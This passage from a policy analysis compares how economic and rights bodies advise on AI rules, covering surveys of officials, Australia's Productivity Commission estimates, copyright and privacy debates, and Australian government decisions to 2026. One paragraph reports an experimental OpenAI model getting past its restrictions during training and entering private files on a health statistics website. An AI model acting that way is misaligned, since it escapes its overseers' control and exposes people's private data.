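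Hooghe also tested whether officials want more power for their own field. She compared the department in charge with the rest of the Commission in nine policy areas. Officials in charge of trade, agriculture, and foreign and security policy wanted clearly more EU authority over their subject than other Commission officials did. There was no reliable difference in the other six areas, and competition officials wanted slightly less than everyone else. Commission officials' opinions lean towards the purpose of their department, but on this evidence they don't generally seek more power for it.

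Egeberg and Stigen, in *Explaining government bureaucrats' behaviour*, used a large survey of Norwegian officials to explain what they do rather than what they believe. An official's position in the organisation was crucial. Education and previous jobs also mattered, but political attitudes did not. If the same holds in Brussels, the one-point difference Hooghe found may have little effect on each department's advice.

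### Choosing the job or being changed by it

Staff could come to share their department's outlook in two ways. People who already like markets may apply to the competition department (selection), or people may come to like markets after years of working there (socialisation). These are hard to tell apart with a single survey, because respondents have already chosen the job and spent some time in it.

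Hooghe leans towards selection, arguing that people settle their economic philosophy earlier in life, though she allows that working at the Commission might shift it. Her figures on a different question give selection some support. Among officials who wanted the Commission to become the government of Europe, 80% said they had joined out of commitment to Europe, against 57% of those who wanted member states to stay in charge, though people may remember their motives in light of their current views. Officials who had previously worked in a national administration were more likely to side with the member states, which looks like an effect of the earlier job. *'Supranationalism' in question*, which draws on a representative survey of Commission staff, finds that roles before recruitment and experience after it both shape beliefs about European integration.

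Comparing how the same person decides in different groups removes selection effects. Cass Sunstein's research on American judges, cited by Banuri and colleagues, made this comparison. It found that both Democratic and Republican appointees vote more ideologically on panels of politically like-minded colleagues than on mixed panels. The mix of people in a group therefore affects decisions even when nobody's convictions have changed.

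Egeberg and Stigen found that the effect of position did not depend on socialisation within the organisation, which suggests a third explanation, that officials may simply do what their post requires. A lawyer who moves from an industry ministry to a data protection authority could be arguing the opposite case within a month without having changed her private views.

It matters which explanation is right when a government reorganises. Suppose it moves an AI testing unit, with all its staff, from the industry ministry to the justice ministry. If selection explains officials' views, the unit's advice will stay the same until the staff leave. If socialisation does, the advice will change gradually over several years. If their current post does, the advice will change as soon as a new superior starts approving the drafts. The Norwegian findings support the last explanation. If it is right, a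 government could change the advice quickly by moving the unit, but the next government could change it back just as quickly by moving the unit again.

### Whether more evidence helps politicians

Officials only advise, and the politicians who decide have stronger reasons to hold on to their opinions. For *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, Baekgaard and colleagues (2019) emailed all 2,445 city councillors in Denmark, and 954 took part. The councillors first said whether they thought public or private providers ran services better, a long-running dispute in Danish local politics. They then compared two schools using invented figures on parent satisfaction. At the better school 84% of parents were satisfied, compared with about three-quarters at the other, but the other school had more satisfied parents in total because it was larger.

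When the researchers called the schools A and B, about three-quarters of councillors picked the right one, whatever their politics. When they labelled one school public and the other private, councillors' answers varied with their politics. They ran the same test with road maintenance. Across the two services, 84% to 98% of councillors whose views best fitted the figures read them correctly, compared with 38% to 61% of those whose views fitted worst. The difference was statistically clear in three of the four comparisons and weaker in the one where a public road contractor did best. A sample of 1,006 Danish citizens showed a similar bias on schools.

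A councillor who knows a lot about private schools might sensibly discount one odd table, so some of this may not be bias. The researchers think bias is more likely, because they had asked for a judgement based only on the figures shown. The figures were fictitious and nothing depended on the answers, so councillors might take more care with a real contract, or they might defend their side harder.

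Another experiment varied the amount of evidence by asking councillors to compare a public and a private provider of rehabilitation after surgery, using results for one, three or five kinds of injury. Every result favoured the same provider by about the same margin. Where the private provider did better, the gap in accuracy between councillors inclined to favour it and those inclined to oppose it grew from 28 percentage points with one result to 50 with five. The gap grew by about as much where the public provider did better. Most of the growth occurred because councillors who liked the findings read them correctly more often as the number of results increased, while accuracy changed little among those who disliked them. Only part of the widening was statistically reliable, so it is safer to conclude that extra evidence did not narrow the gap.

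*Motivated reasoning and policy information* reports that requiring people to justify their answers reduced bias among members of the public but could increase it among politicians, possibly because voters and rivals punish politicians who change their minds. These findings complicate the advocates model, since a rights ministry that expects the head of government to misread half its findings has less reason to look for them.

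### What officials and legislators think of AI rules

Surveys about AI rules mostly compare political parties, and most come from the United States. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 elected officials from counties, towns and townships in 2022 and 504 in 2023, before and after ChatGPT's release. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74%. It rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats, halving the gap between the parties. The survey covered the same kinds of office both times, so where officials work can't explain the increase. However, 52% of the officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, so they may change their minds again.

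For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) surveyed state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 on a question close to the one that divides economic and rights bodies. They asked which view was closer to the truth: that AI's benefits for innovation are tremendous and its risks manageable, or that its social and ethical risks are a major concern. The second view was chosen by 73%, including 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans. The parties disagreed about remedies, as 67% of Democrats but only 38% of Republicans preferred formal regulation to softer oversight. Only 129 of the 7,355 legislators contacted took part, so these percentages are rough.

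Jacobson and colleagues also made four case studies of AI lawmaking in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado. How the problem was described mattered there, much as it had for the World Bank's staff. In 2019 Idaho legislators considered a bill on software that helps decide whether to release defendants before trial. The first draft required proof that the software was free of bias, and opponents denied that there was any bias to find. The sponsors dropped that requirement, focused on transparency instead, and won a unanimous vote. Two years later, Colorado legislators debated the use of AI in insurance pricing as a question of racial discrimination and split along party lines.

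Newer polls are smaller or cover other questions. In February 2026 the Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) reported that 57% of aides in the US Congress wanted a combination of federal and state rules. According to Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026), a March poll of 40 Ohio legislators found them undecided about how to regulate AI and who should do it. In Britain, PublicTechnology's *Two thirds of officials expect AI to benefit government* (2025) reported that 65% of 101 civil servants polled by YouGov expected the government's plans to use AI in its own work to have a good effect. This doesn't show what they think about rules for anyone else. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) surveyed 29 European experts over two rounds, only five of whom worked for the Commission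 or the European Parliament.

None of these surveys compares officials in economic bodies with officials in rights bodies. The most suitable design so far is in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which showed citizens of seven countries pairs of hypothetical AI regulations with randomly varied features. On average, people preferred safety to innovation, government authority to private authority, and international rules to national ones. Researchers could offer the same choices to staff at an industry ministry and a data protection authority, asking each official once for their own preference and once for what their employer would recommend. If the two staffs had similar personal preferences and differed only when answering for their employers, their jobs would explain the difference. If their personal preferences also differed, the likelier cause would be that the agencies hire people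 with different views or shape their views after they join. Researchers would need to survey the same people again some years later to tell which.

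## Official reports that answer the same question differently

Ministers mostly work from what their agencies publish. Australia's economic and rights bodies can be compared closely because, between them, they have taken positions on the same three proposals: the guardrails (binding duties on developers and users of high-risk AI), a text and data mining exception, and new privacy duties for organisations that hold personal data.

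The Productivity Commission's inquiry into data and digital technology is the economic side of the comparison. Treasurer Jim Chalmers asked the Commission to identify reforms that could "materially boost" productivity growth and, where possible, measure their benefits. His terms of reference, reprinted in the Commission's interim report of August 2025, also allowed evidence on service quality and on how households would share the gains. The Commission received more than 700 submissions and delivered its final report on 10 December.

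The table compares the Commission's approach with those of three rights bodies. The Commission explained its method at length, but the entries for the rights bodies are inferences from the positions they took and the laws they administer.

| | Productivity Commission | Human Rights Commission | Privacy regulator | Attorney-General |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question asked | Does the rule raise or lower productivity? | Do people keep their rights as the technology spreads? | Can people trust organisations with their data? | Do developers pay creators for what they use? |
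| Unit of account | Dollars of GDP | Each person's rights | Each person's privacy, and public trust | Creators' control and income |
| Default when evidence is missing | Keep existing law and monitor | Build in safeguards | Apply a general duty to new practices | Require permission |
| Who must prove what | Supporters of an AI rule must show a gap that other laws cannot fill | Whoever uses the technology must show that it respects rights | The organisation must justify its use of data | The developer must obtain a licence |
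| Evidence that counts | Productivity studies, company surveys, compliance costs | Complaints, inquiries, public consultation | Effects on individuals, community trust | Reports from creators, collecting societies and technology firms |

The Human Rights Commission's position is the most general. In 2021, three years before the government proposed the guardrails, it ended a three-year investigation by calling for innovation with "robust human rights safeguards", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Australian Human Rights Commission's Human Rights & Technology Final Report*. The Australian Human Rights Commission (2023) later pointed to guidance it had written with the Actuaries Institute on discrimination in insurance pricing. If software lets an insurer price policies with half the staff, the gain shows up in GDP, but the loss to a customer who pays more because of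 a disability does not, since her extra premium is someone else's income.

The Productivity Commission's default of keeping existing law benefits different sides in different disputes. It suited developers because it meant no guardrails, and it suited creators because it meant no copyright exception.

### Where the A$116 billion comes from

The Productivity Commission estimated that AI could add A$116 billion to Australia's GDP. It started from a cautious American estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu. He multiplied the share of economic activity that AI will affect (4.6%) by the efficiency gain in that activity (11.5%) to get a ten-year gain of 0.53% in multifactor productivity (output relative to labour and capital combined). The Commission used the same method with different values for both inputs.

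Acemoglu assumed that AI could help with 20% of tasks and would be profitable to use in 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks. The Commission accepted the 20% but assumed that AI would be profitable in 70% of those tasks, so it would affect 14% of activity. The 70% is the average of 50% for systems that companies build for themselves and 90% for ready-made products, which the Commission assumed would each make up half of AI use.

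To estimate the efficiency gain, Acemoglu and the Commission both started from studies suggesting that AI saves 21.5% of the labour on a task. Acemoglu multiplied this by labour's share of output, a little over half, because he assumed that AI saves only labour. The Commission assumed that in half of cases AI saves capital too, since a programmer who finishes sooner also frees a laptop and a desk. That assumption raises the estimated gain to 16.4%.

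Multiplying 14% by 16.4% gives 2.3%. Dividing that by labour's share of output, 53%, gives a 4.3% rise in labour productivity. For Australia's A$2.67 trillion economy, 4.3% is A$116 billion, or A$4,400 per person. This is the extra output in a single year once the decade's gains have arrived, although the Commission described it as extra GDP "over the next decade", which sounds like a ten-year total.

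Most of the difference from Acemoglu comes from the assumption about profitability. Replacing the Commission's 70% with his 23%, and keeping its other assumptions, lowers the estimate from A$116 billion to about A$38 billion. The Commission called its figure a "back of the envelope estimate". Other studies put the gain between 0.5% and 13%, and the Commission valued a 0.5% gain at A$26 billion. The task studies also tested models that developers have since replaced with much better ones, so the true gain may well be larger.

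### How much would have to depend on the rule

The A$116 billion is an estimate of what AI might add in total. Ministers needed to know how much of it a particular rule would prevent, but the calculation does not include guardrails, privacy law or copyright.

The guardrails would leave the country worse off only if the AI gains they blocked each year were worth more than the harm they prevented minus what companies spent on complying. The table gives the share of AI's gains they would have to block to break even, using the Commission's main figure and its low one.

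| Yearly value of harm prevented, after compliance costs | Share of A$116 billion the rule would have to block | Share of A$26 billion the rule would have to block |
|---|---|---|
| A$1 billion | 0.9% | 4% |
| A$5 billion | 4.3% | 19% |
| A$10 billion | 8.6% | 38% |

If the gains build up evenly over ten years, losing 0.9% of them is like delaying AI across the economy by about a month. A badly designed rule could seemingly do that easily, but the guardrails were meant for high-risk uses. If those uses produced a fifth of the gains, about A$23 billion, the rule would have to stop roughly one in 23 of them to cost A$1 billion, and more than two in five to cost A$10 billion. The Commission's calculation has no figure for the harm prevented or the uses lost, so its estimate can't settle the matter.

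Regulation might even encourage investment, since the Commission accepted that reliable rules can build trust and make businesses more willing to invest. Its evidence that regulation discourages investment came partly from companies. An industry association described a "wait-and-see" effect, the accounting software firm MYOB wanted to know the status and timing of the guardrails, and the health company Montu worried about overreach but added that a lack of clear rules also creates risks. Much of this is a complaint about uncertainty, which the government could have ended either by enacting the guardrails or by dropping them.

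The Commission's more concrete evidence concerned the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation. After it took effect, investment in European technology start-ups fell by 24% relative to the United States, and the number of new apps entering the market halved. The Commission acknowledged that most of the studies behind this evidence cover the short term and that the law also affected American firms. The studies measure the law's costs to companies but not its benefits to the people it protects.

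Critics objected to the measure itself. The media workers' union MEAA, in its *Submission to the Productivity Commission Interim Report* (2025), doubted that higher productivity still leads to higher wages. The figure of A$4,400 per person does not resolve this, because it is an average and the calculation does not show who receives the money. The think tank Per Capita, in its *Submission to the Productivity Commission’s Five pillars of productivity inquiry* (2025), objected that the debate was ignoring costs such as harm to workers and breaches of copyright and privacy. The Commission discussed bias, fraud, emissions and workplace monitoring, but put a dollar figure only on the gains. It also pointed out that GDP misses some benefits, because official statistics undercount free digital services.

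The estimate did not determine the Commission's advice either. *Productivity Commission calls for less regulation to drive AI adoption* (Pollock, 2025) reported the same 2.3% in August. By December the Commission had rewritten its privacy proposal and replaced its open question about copyright with advice to wait, but it had not changed the estimate.

### Checking old laws before writing new ones

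The guardrails came from an economic body, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, which had first published them as voluntary standards. The Productivity Commission approved of the voluntary version. The guardrails covered testing, risk planning and openness about data, and many large companies said they already followed these practices.

It opposed making them compulsory, partly because other laws already cover many of the same harms. Makers of medical devices, for example, already face similar requirements, so a second set would raise their costs without making the devices safer. The proposal would also have treated every general-purpose model above an unspecified technical threshold as high-risk, which could have caught everyday tools such as ChatGPT and brought far more than a fifth of AI's gains under the rule. Finally, the proposal would have regulated how companies manage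 risk, which does not directly prevent harm.

The Commission wanted each regulator to look for gaps in its own laws first, then amend those laws, and write AI-specific rules only as a last resort. Its model was the medicines regulator's 2025 review, which found the existing law largely suitable but raised doubts about whether terms such as "manufacturer" covered everyone who builds an AI device. Another example was a 2024 law that made it a crime to share sexual images of people without their consent. It applies whether the image is real or AI-generated, so it won't become obsolete when the software changes.

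The Human Technology Institute (2025), a research centre in Sydney, argued for proactive regulation. It proposed to the inquiry that a quick check for gaps run alongside work on the guardrails. ADM+S, a research centre on automated decision-making, told the Commission that AI systems are so complex and opaque that existing laws are extremely hard to apply to them. For example, discrimination law already protects a job applicant whom software rejects because of her race. But to use that protection she has to find out what the software did, and the employer who bought the software may not know. Compulsory testing and record-keeping might give her the evidence.

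The Commission replied that problems of legal responsibility differ from one law to another, so the guardrails would be unnecessary in some cases and insufficient in others. That is a good reason to check each law, but it doesn't settle what should happen in the meantime. Checking first spares companies from rules that may prove unnecessary, but it leaves the applicant without evidence until the checks are finished, and the critics would accept some unnecessary rules to avoid that.

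### Data access and privacy

The Commission's other headline figure, up to A$10 billion a year, concerns the Consumer Data Right rather than AI training. This scheme lets customers send their bank and energy records to other companies. Studies of data sharing estimate the benefits at 1% to 2.5% of GDP, or A$28 billion to A$69 billion in Australia. A more cautious method, which treats data as one part of the country's capital, gave less than 0.5%. The Commission settled on 0.5%, or A$13 billion, for all its data reforms together. It assumed that any one reform might deliver 10% to 75% of this, or A$1 billion to A$10 billion.

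At the top of the range, one reform would therefore produce three-quarters of the total. The Commission used the same range for the data that privacy reform might unlock, but the two reforms cannot both be worth A$10 billion if they and a third, on digital financial reporting, are supposed to total A$13 billion. Banks also report spending A$1.5 billion to introduce the Consumer Data Right.

On privacy, the Commission estimated that the Privacy Act costs 10,000 or so large companies about A$2 billion a year in total. It took average spending from an international survey of privacy professionals and divided it by five, because the survey over-represented companies that spend heavily on privacy. It conceded that dividing by five was "somewhat arbitrary". Without that adjustment, the estimate is A$9 billion. Both figures cover compliance with the whole Act, and a reform would save only part of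 that cost. A 10% saving would be worth A$200 million on the lower figure and A$900 million on the higher one.

The interim report's draft recommendations, listed by Digital Rights Watch (2025), proposed a second, outcomes-based way of complying with the Act and advised against giving people a right to have their data erased. The privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), argued that reforms should make community trust a key objective, and supported a test of whether an organisation's use of data is "fair and reasonable". In December the Commission recommended a duty in almost exactly those terms, and its recommendations no longer included advice about erasure.

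Both bodies wanted the test, the regulator to improve individuals' privacy and the Commission to replace detailed rules that can turn consent into a "tick box" exercise. The Commission also wanted to phase out the Act's existing principles. If the regulator and the courts interpret "fair and reasonable" loosely, companies will gain more than the people whose data they hold, and the agreement between the two bodies may not last.

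The duty is also somewhat inconsistent with the Commission's case against the guardrails. The Commission argued partly that new and untested general rules create uncertainty, but companies would also have to learn what "fair and reasonable" means. The Law Society of NSW (2025), commenting on the interim version, feared that the Commission's proposals would increase the regulatory and compliance burden, which is the kind of objection the Commission itself makes. The Commission could answer that its duty applies to every technology and amends a law that companies already know.

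### The case for waiting on copyright

The A$116 billion estimate has the least to do with copyright, because it counts the gains from using AI at work, and Australian businesses can already use models trained overseas. The Commission expected most of the benefits to come from using models rather than training them. A copyright exception might attract some training and data centres, but the Commission found no modelling of how much. For the UK, the consultancy Europe Economics estimated that an exception for commercial use would raise related investment by £0.8 billion to £1.8 billion, which the Commission considered very modest for an economy of that size. UTS (2025), an article from the University of Technology Sydney, had questioned in September whether productivity gains could justify an exception, and this evidence supports that doubt.

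The chair of the Tech Council of Australia, Scott Farquhar, said publicly that copyright law was keeping AI companies from training or hosting models in the country. Copyright Agency's *Response to Productivity Commission interim report* (2025) denied that data centres needed an exception and blamed multinational companies for the demand. The Commission divided the works that developers want into two groups and found some truth on each side. Developers can find and pay the owners of books, films and music, and licensing of these works was already growing. The open web has more than 200 million active sites, many with no named owner, and finding and paying the owner of a small blog would cost a developer more than the text is worth to them. Yet Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, supplies an estimated 70% to 90% of the training text for many language models.

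An exception for the open web alone would undercut licences that publishers were already selling, because newspapers publish the same articles online and in print. The Commission also considered letting one collecting society license everybody's work unless an owner objected, but the society would have to keep records on hundreds of millions of sites and divide small payments among millions of people.

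It advised the government to spend three years monitoring whether a market for licensing websites develops, how AI affects creators' royalties, and how foreign courts limit their own exceptions. Its strongest argument is that an exception could do harm that can't be undone, because parliament could repeal it but models would keep what they had learned from creators' works. If waiting turned out to be the mistake, Australia would have lost three years of investment that might never have come anyway. But waiting will probably make an exception harder to introduce, because publishers will have sold licences in the meantime.

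### Four British options without a total

On the same question, Parliament required the British government to assess the economic impact of four options on copyright owners and on those who develop or use AI, including small businesses. The government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the impact assessment published with its March report, describes the likely direction of each option's effects but does not estimate costs or benefits in money or identify a preferred option.

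| Option | Licensing income | AI development in the UK | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the current law | Grows, slowly or quickly | Largely excludes training of general-purpose models | Foreign courts, and tools that block copying |
| Require licences, even for models from abroad | Probably rises | Becomes more expensive | Whether developers withdraw their models |
| Broad exception | Probably falls | Gains most | Energy costs and other obstacles |
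| Exception with an opt-out | Could rise or fall | Gains less than under a broad exception | How many owners opt out, and whether developers comply |

It does estimate the size of the two industries. Creative industries produced £146 billion in 2024, but £62 billion of that came from software and computer services, which include AI developers. The AI sector itself produced about £12 billion. Officials projected that it would produce £20 billion to £90 billion in 2030, assuming growth of 10% to 40% a year, rates based on earlier technologies such as railways and mobile phones. Wider use of AI across the economy could add £55 billion to £140 billion in 2030, based on OECD estimates. As in Australia, these totals show what is at stake but give little indication of how much of it copyright affects.

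In one survey, about 1% of British businesses said that legal risks over copyright were stopping or delaying their use of AI. If those businesses accounted for 1% of the expected gain from AI, copyright would cost £0.55 billion to £1.4 billion a year by 2030. The creative industries, excluding software and computer services, produce £84 billion, so a reform that reduced their output by 1% would cost £0.84 billion, which is within that range. If the effects are this small on both sides, the figures could support either answer. The 1% share of the gain and the 1% fall in output are assumptions, not forecasts, and a copyright exception might remove only part of the businesses' legal risk.

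The government could not measure the cost of negotiating licences, how well tools that block copying work, how far copyright holds back companies that adapt existing models, or how AI will affect creative jobs. Because foreign law was so uncertain, officials compared the options under two scenarios. In the first, developers continue to train abroad without paying. A British copyright exception would then take little from creators, who would earn little from open websites anyway, and give developers little that they didn't already have. In the second, foreign courts or better blocking tools lead to more licensing. An exception would then make the UK more attractive to developers, but creators would lose more from it. A ruling by American courts would therefore show how much was at stake, but the two sides would still disagree.

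Interested parties supplied much of the other evidence. A musicians' organisation reported that 99% of the creators it surveyed said developers had copied their work without consent. In a survey for a technology trade association, 83% of 500 people in the British AI industry thought that having to disclose training data would probably delay products. The government pointed out that the association's members largely want an exception. It also reported that Meta had held back a model from the EU in 2024, citing unpredictable regulation, but that leading developers had not pulled out of the EU over its disclosure rules. It has commissioned research to help develop a method for quantifying the effects of copyright reform.

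### Where the bodies agree

The British government and Australia's Productivity Commission were waiting for much the same information: American court decisions, the growth of licensing, and better technical controls. Both expected the market for licensing books, news and music to keep growing without new laws. The Law Council of Australia also thought existing copyright law was unlikely to need major reform. On privacy, the Commission and the regulator supported the same test. On high-risk AI, the Commission and several of its critics wanted regulators to check existing laws for gaps.

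The Commission and the Attorney-General both opposed an exception in 2025, but the Commission thought one might become appropriate if creators' incomes held up and the legal questions were resolved. The Attorney-General had presented the choice as a question of fairness to creators.

The Commission's advice to wait came in December, some weeks after ministers had ruled out the exception, as its report acknowledged. The government had also moved away from the guardrails, in a National AI Plan that the Commission welcomed. So the December report isn't evidence that economic advice persuaded ministers on either point. The Commission might have reached the same view on copyright from hundreds of submissions without the announcement, or it might have seen no use in recommending what the government had just refused. Australia must hold a federal election before the Commission's three years of monitoring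 would end in December 2028, so the government that asked for the advice may not be the one that decides whether to order a review.

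## Australia's copyright and guardrail decisions, 2024 to 2026

The Productivity Commission could only advise. Ministers decided what to do about the guardrails and copyright, and in 2026 the Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, took charge of large parts of both issues.

### How the guardrails disappeared

In September 2024 the Department of Industry, Science and Resources proposed ten binding duties for organisations that develop or use high-risk AI. The department could consult and draft, but only parliament could make the duties binding. Matulionyte (2024) noted in *Australia's proposed Guardrails for High-Risk AI and Copyright Law* that the EU's AI Act had strongly influenced the proposal. In November a Senate committee gave the department political support by calling for a dedicated law on high-risk AI covering the whole economy (iTnews, *Gov should regulate 'high-risk' uses of AI, inquiry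 finds*).

One of the ten duties would have required developers to obtain their training data legally and disclose where it came from. Matulionyte, who teaches at Macquarie Law School, welcomed this because copyright owners need to know who has copied their work before they can sell a licence or sue. She also asked which country's law would decide whether a developer had obtained data legally. A company that copied Australian novels in California might argue that American fair use made the copying legal.

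In August 2025 the Productivity Commission asked the government to pause the guardrails until regulators had checked existing laws for gaps. The main dispute over the guardrails was therefore between two economic bodies, and both could argue that their position helped growth. The Commission feared losing investment, while a department that wants businesses to adopt AI has reason to worry that customers will avoid AI they don't trust. The government made that argument in its plan that December. The department's minister also has to answer for AI that goes wrong, whereas the Commission runs no AI programmes and nobody would blame it for an accident. An economic body will probably argue about investment and adoption, but knowing that it is an economic body doesn't help much in predicting which side it will take.

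Labor won the May 2025 election, held between the department's proposal and the Commission's request, but Tim Ayres replaced Ed Husic, the industry minister who had published the guardrails. On 2 December 2025 the government released its National AI Plan. The safety chapter, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, made existing laws the foundation for dealing with AI's risks, left each regulator responsible for its own field and promised targeted new laws where needed. It did not mention the guardrails or give a reason for leaving them out.

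The plan was close to the Commission's August request, which may have persuaded ministers. But a new minister might have dropped his predecessor's scheme even without advice.

The department that had written the guardrails then coordinated the government's reply to the Senate committee. The government tabled the reply on 1 April 2026, about 16 months after the committee reported, and again relied on existing laws (Australian Government, 2026). The reply listed 21 other agencies that the department had consulted, from Defence to the electoral commission. The list included the Attorney-General's Department but not the Human Rights Commission or the privacy regulator.

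### Who does the guardrails' work now

The government divided the work among ministers. In July 2026 six of them published *AI Consumer safety priorities* (Rowland, Wells and colleagues), which lists priorities and names a leader for each. The table combines that list with the plan, the reply to the Senate committee and an announcement Albanese made in November.

| Area | Who is responsible | Most recent step |
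|---|---|---|
| Automated decisions by companies | Attorney-General, through the Privacy Act | Disclosure duty takes effect on 10 December 2026 |
| Automated decisions by federal agencies | Attorney-General | Framework in development |
| Harm from online products | Communications minister | Promised a law creating a "digital duty of care" |
| AI at work | Employment minister | Talks with employers and unions |
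| Consumer risks, such as prices set by watching shoppers | Assistant minister in the Treasury portfolio | Studying options |
| Medical devices | Medicines regulator | Existing law applies; review finished in 2025 |
| The most capable models | AI Safety Institute, and later a new regulator | Institute is testing models; regulator awaits a law |

A job applicant who suspects that hiring software rejected her because of her race might have found evidence in the tests and records that the guardrails would have required. Under the new privacy duty, an employer that the Act covers must state in its privacy policy the kinds of decisions it largely automates and the kinds of personal information it uses. She can learn from the policy that the employer uses such software, but not how it handled her application.

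The privacy duty is weaker than the proposed guardrails but has lasted longer. Parliament passed it in late 2024, within months of the department's proposal, with a delayed start. The guardrails existed only in a consultation paper and were dropped within 15 months. The duty has probably lasted partly because it is law. It also costs companies far less, so fewer had a reason to fight it.

### Binding duties return for frontier AI

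*Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute* (Ayres and Charlton, November 2025) announced a body to evaluate new AI capabilities. The government gave it A$29.8 million over four years and specified that it would not be a regulator. By July 2026, however, Andrew Charlton, the assistant technology minister, had indicated that new regulatory powers were under consideration, according to Kate Chaney's *Labor signals stronger approach to AI risks* (2026), an item on the independent MP's website.

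In June an experimental OpenAI model got past its restrictions during training and entered a section of a health statistics website that held private files. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026) reported that OpenAI told the government in September by writing to a general inbox that officials checked once a day. The government commissioned a rapid review. On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 of its recommendations and announced a regulator for frontier AI companies, with a law to back it.

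Under that law, companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls throughout development and use, and report incidents quickly, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). The regulator could impose significant penalties. Developers would also have to assess risks and keep publishing information about their safety frameworks, according to White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*.

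Charlton's remarks came two months before the government learned of the breach, so the breach can't be the whole reason for the change. It probably shaped the details, since a duty to report incidents quickly is an obvious response to a three-month silence. Defence Minister Richard Marles joined Albanese in calling for outside assessment of models. The security failure brought about the change in two months, after the industry department's consultation had failed to do so in more than a year.

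The new duties cover much less than the guardrails would have. As announced, they apply to companies that build the most advanced models, so they would not cover a bank with its own credit-scoring program. High-risk AI in hiring, lending and policing remains with the ministers and regulators in the table, and the government relies on older laws for most high-risk uses.

### The Attorney-General's refusal

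The Attorney-General, Michelle Rowland, led on copyright and ruled out a text and data mining exception on 26 October 2025. She could do this by press release, without parliament's approval, because she was declining to change the law. The next day she told parliament that she was reconvening a group of creators, media companies and technology firms to discuss what else might change (Attorney-General's Department, *Questions without notice artificial intelligence*, 2025). The group was to discuss licensing arrangements that could support AI development, how copyright applies to material made with AI, and cheaper ways to enforce small claims.

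Susan Templeman, the government's special envoy for the arts, attributed the rejected idea to the Productivity Commission, "who look at things from their angle" (Templeman, 2025), although the Commission had asked about an exception without recommending one. Her remark illustrates a weakness in the theory that rival bodies improve decisions. If politicians expect an economic body to favour industry, they may treat even its questions as lobbying and give its evidence less weight.

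The government held to its refusal for the next eight months, repeating it in the December plan and the April reply to the Senate committee. According to Lawyers Weekly's *AI transforming our profession, A-G Rowland tells in-house lawyers*, Rowland told company lawyers in 2026 that she had been extremely proud to announce the refusal and that there were no plans to weaken copyright.

### The Prime Minister's promise and his new office

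AI companies kept up the pressure in early July 2026, offering to set up a fund for creators, and Anthropic wanted to be able to train its models legally in Australia before listing on the stock exchange (So 2026, *AI companies’ pitch of creatives-focused fund faces pushback in copyright law impasse*).

A week later Albanese gave a speech at the University of Sydney that offered something to both sides. He promised the law would let writers, musicians, artists and journalists keep ownership and control of their work, including its price, and called anything less "theft". He also said the government was serious about attracting frontier AI investment and that he wanted foreign companies to develop AI in Australia. He argued that no country had got copyright right, so the best way to protect artists was for Australia to be involved in AI training.

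Albanese announced "Australian Standards for AI", a law that would cover data centres as well as copyright. Operators of large data centres would have to underwrite new power supply, pay for their grid connections and put at least as much energy into the grid as they took out. The release from Albanese and colleagues described a single framework for "large data centres and AI training". Albanese said the government had previously handled AI issue by issue. He planned to seek state leaders' agreement in August and bring the bill to parliament early in 2027. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* called the plan a significant change of policy.

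Albanese set up the Office of AI in his own department that day by executive decision, and it has no statutory powers. Ministers kept their responsibilities. The Attorney-General continued to run the copyright consultation, and the Treasurer was to handle AI's part in raising productivity. The Office took on the design of the new law. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet lists the industry minister, his assistant minister and their department as the Office's close partners, but not the Attorney-General, although strong copyright protection is part of the Office's brief.

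### Two proposals, both with an opt-out

On 15 September David Pocock, an independent senator, tabled screenshots of confidential consultation papers titled "AI on Australian Terms". According to Information Age, the papers set out two proposals. Under a quota scheme, an AI company could train on any unprotected Australian material once it had made financial deals with enough rights-holding companies. Under a collective licensing scheme, an AI company would sign deals with rights holders' organisations, which could license the work of everyone in their industry, including non-members. Under either scheme, creators who objected would have to "digitally protect" their work.

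For example, a photographer in Hobart might sell prints from her own website and belong to no organisation. Under present law, a developer needs her permission to copy her pictures in Australia. Under the quota scheme, the developer could copy them after signing enough deals with other people, and it is unclear what she would be paid. Under collective licensing, an organisation she had never joined would negotiate for her and presumably owe her a share. Under either scheme, she could refuse only by finding a technical means of protection and applying it to every copy she controls.

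Michaelia Cash, the opposition's legal affairs spokeswoman, said this was a text and data mining exception with an opt-out, which the government had ruled out. The government could reply that both new schemes involve payment, unlike the exception Rowland rejected. But Rowland had also objected to the lack of permission, and developers would still not need the photographer's consent.

Albanese's July promise is harder to reconcile with the papers. Under them, an artist who protects her work controls the price, but someone else sets the price for an artist who does nothing. The papers listed control and compensation among their principles, along with certainty for AI companies. Labor said it was still consulting and wanted creators to have both control and compensation.

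Later accounts of the options differ. On 19 October the publishers' group News/Media Alliance (2026) and dozens of other organisations wrote to Albanese, describing a funding pool, a set number of deals and, separately, a form of collective licensing. On 2 November the Digital Creators Coalition (2026) listed licensing by statute, collective licensing and quotas, and noted that the government had released no legislative text. The options may have changed during consultation, or different groups may have seen different papers.

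### Supporters, critics and a former regulator

Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, was in Australia that week to meet officials. She reportedly said the company wasn't ready to discuss training models in the country unless negotiations could get past copyright. Dean Ormston, who runs the music licensing body APRA AMCOS, replied that investment conditional on rewriting a country's law "is not investment". His organisation wants AI companies to train in Australia under licences, but it told the parliamentary committee on AI that no major AI platform had asked it for one in four years.

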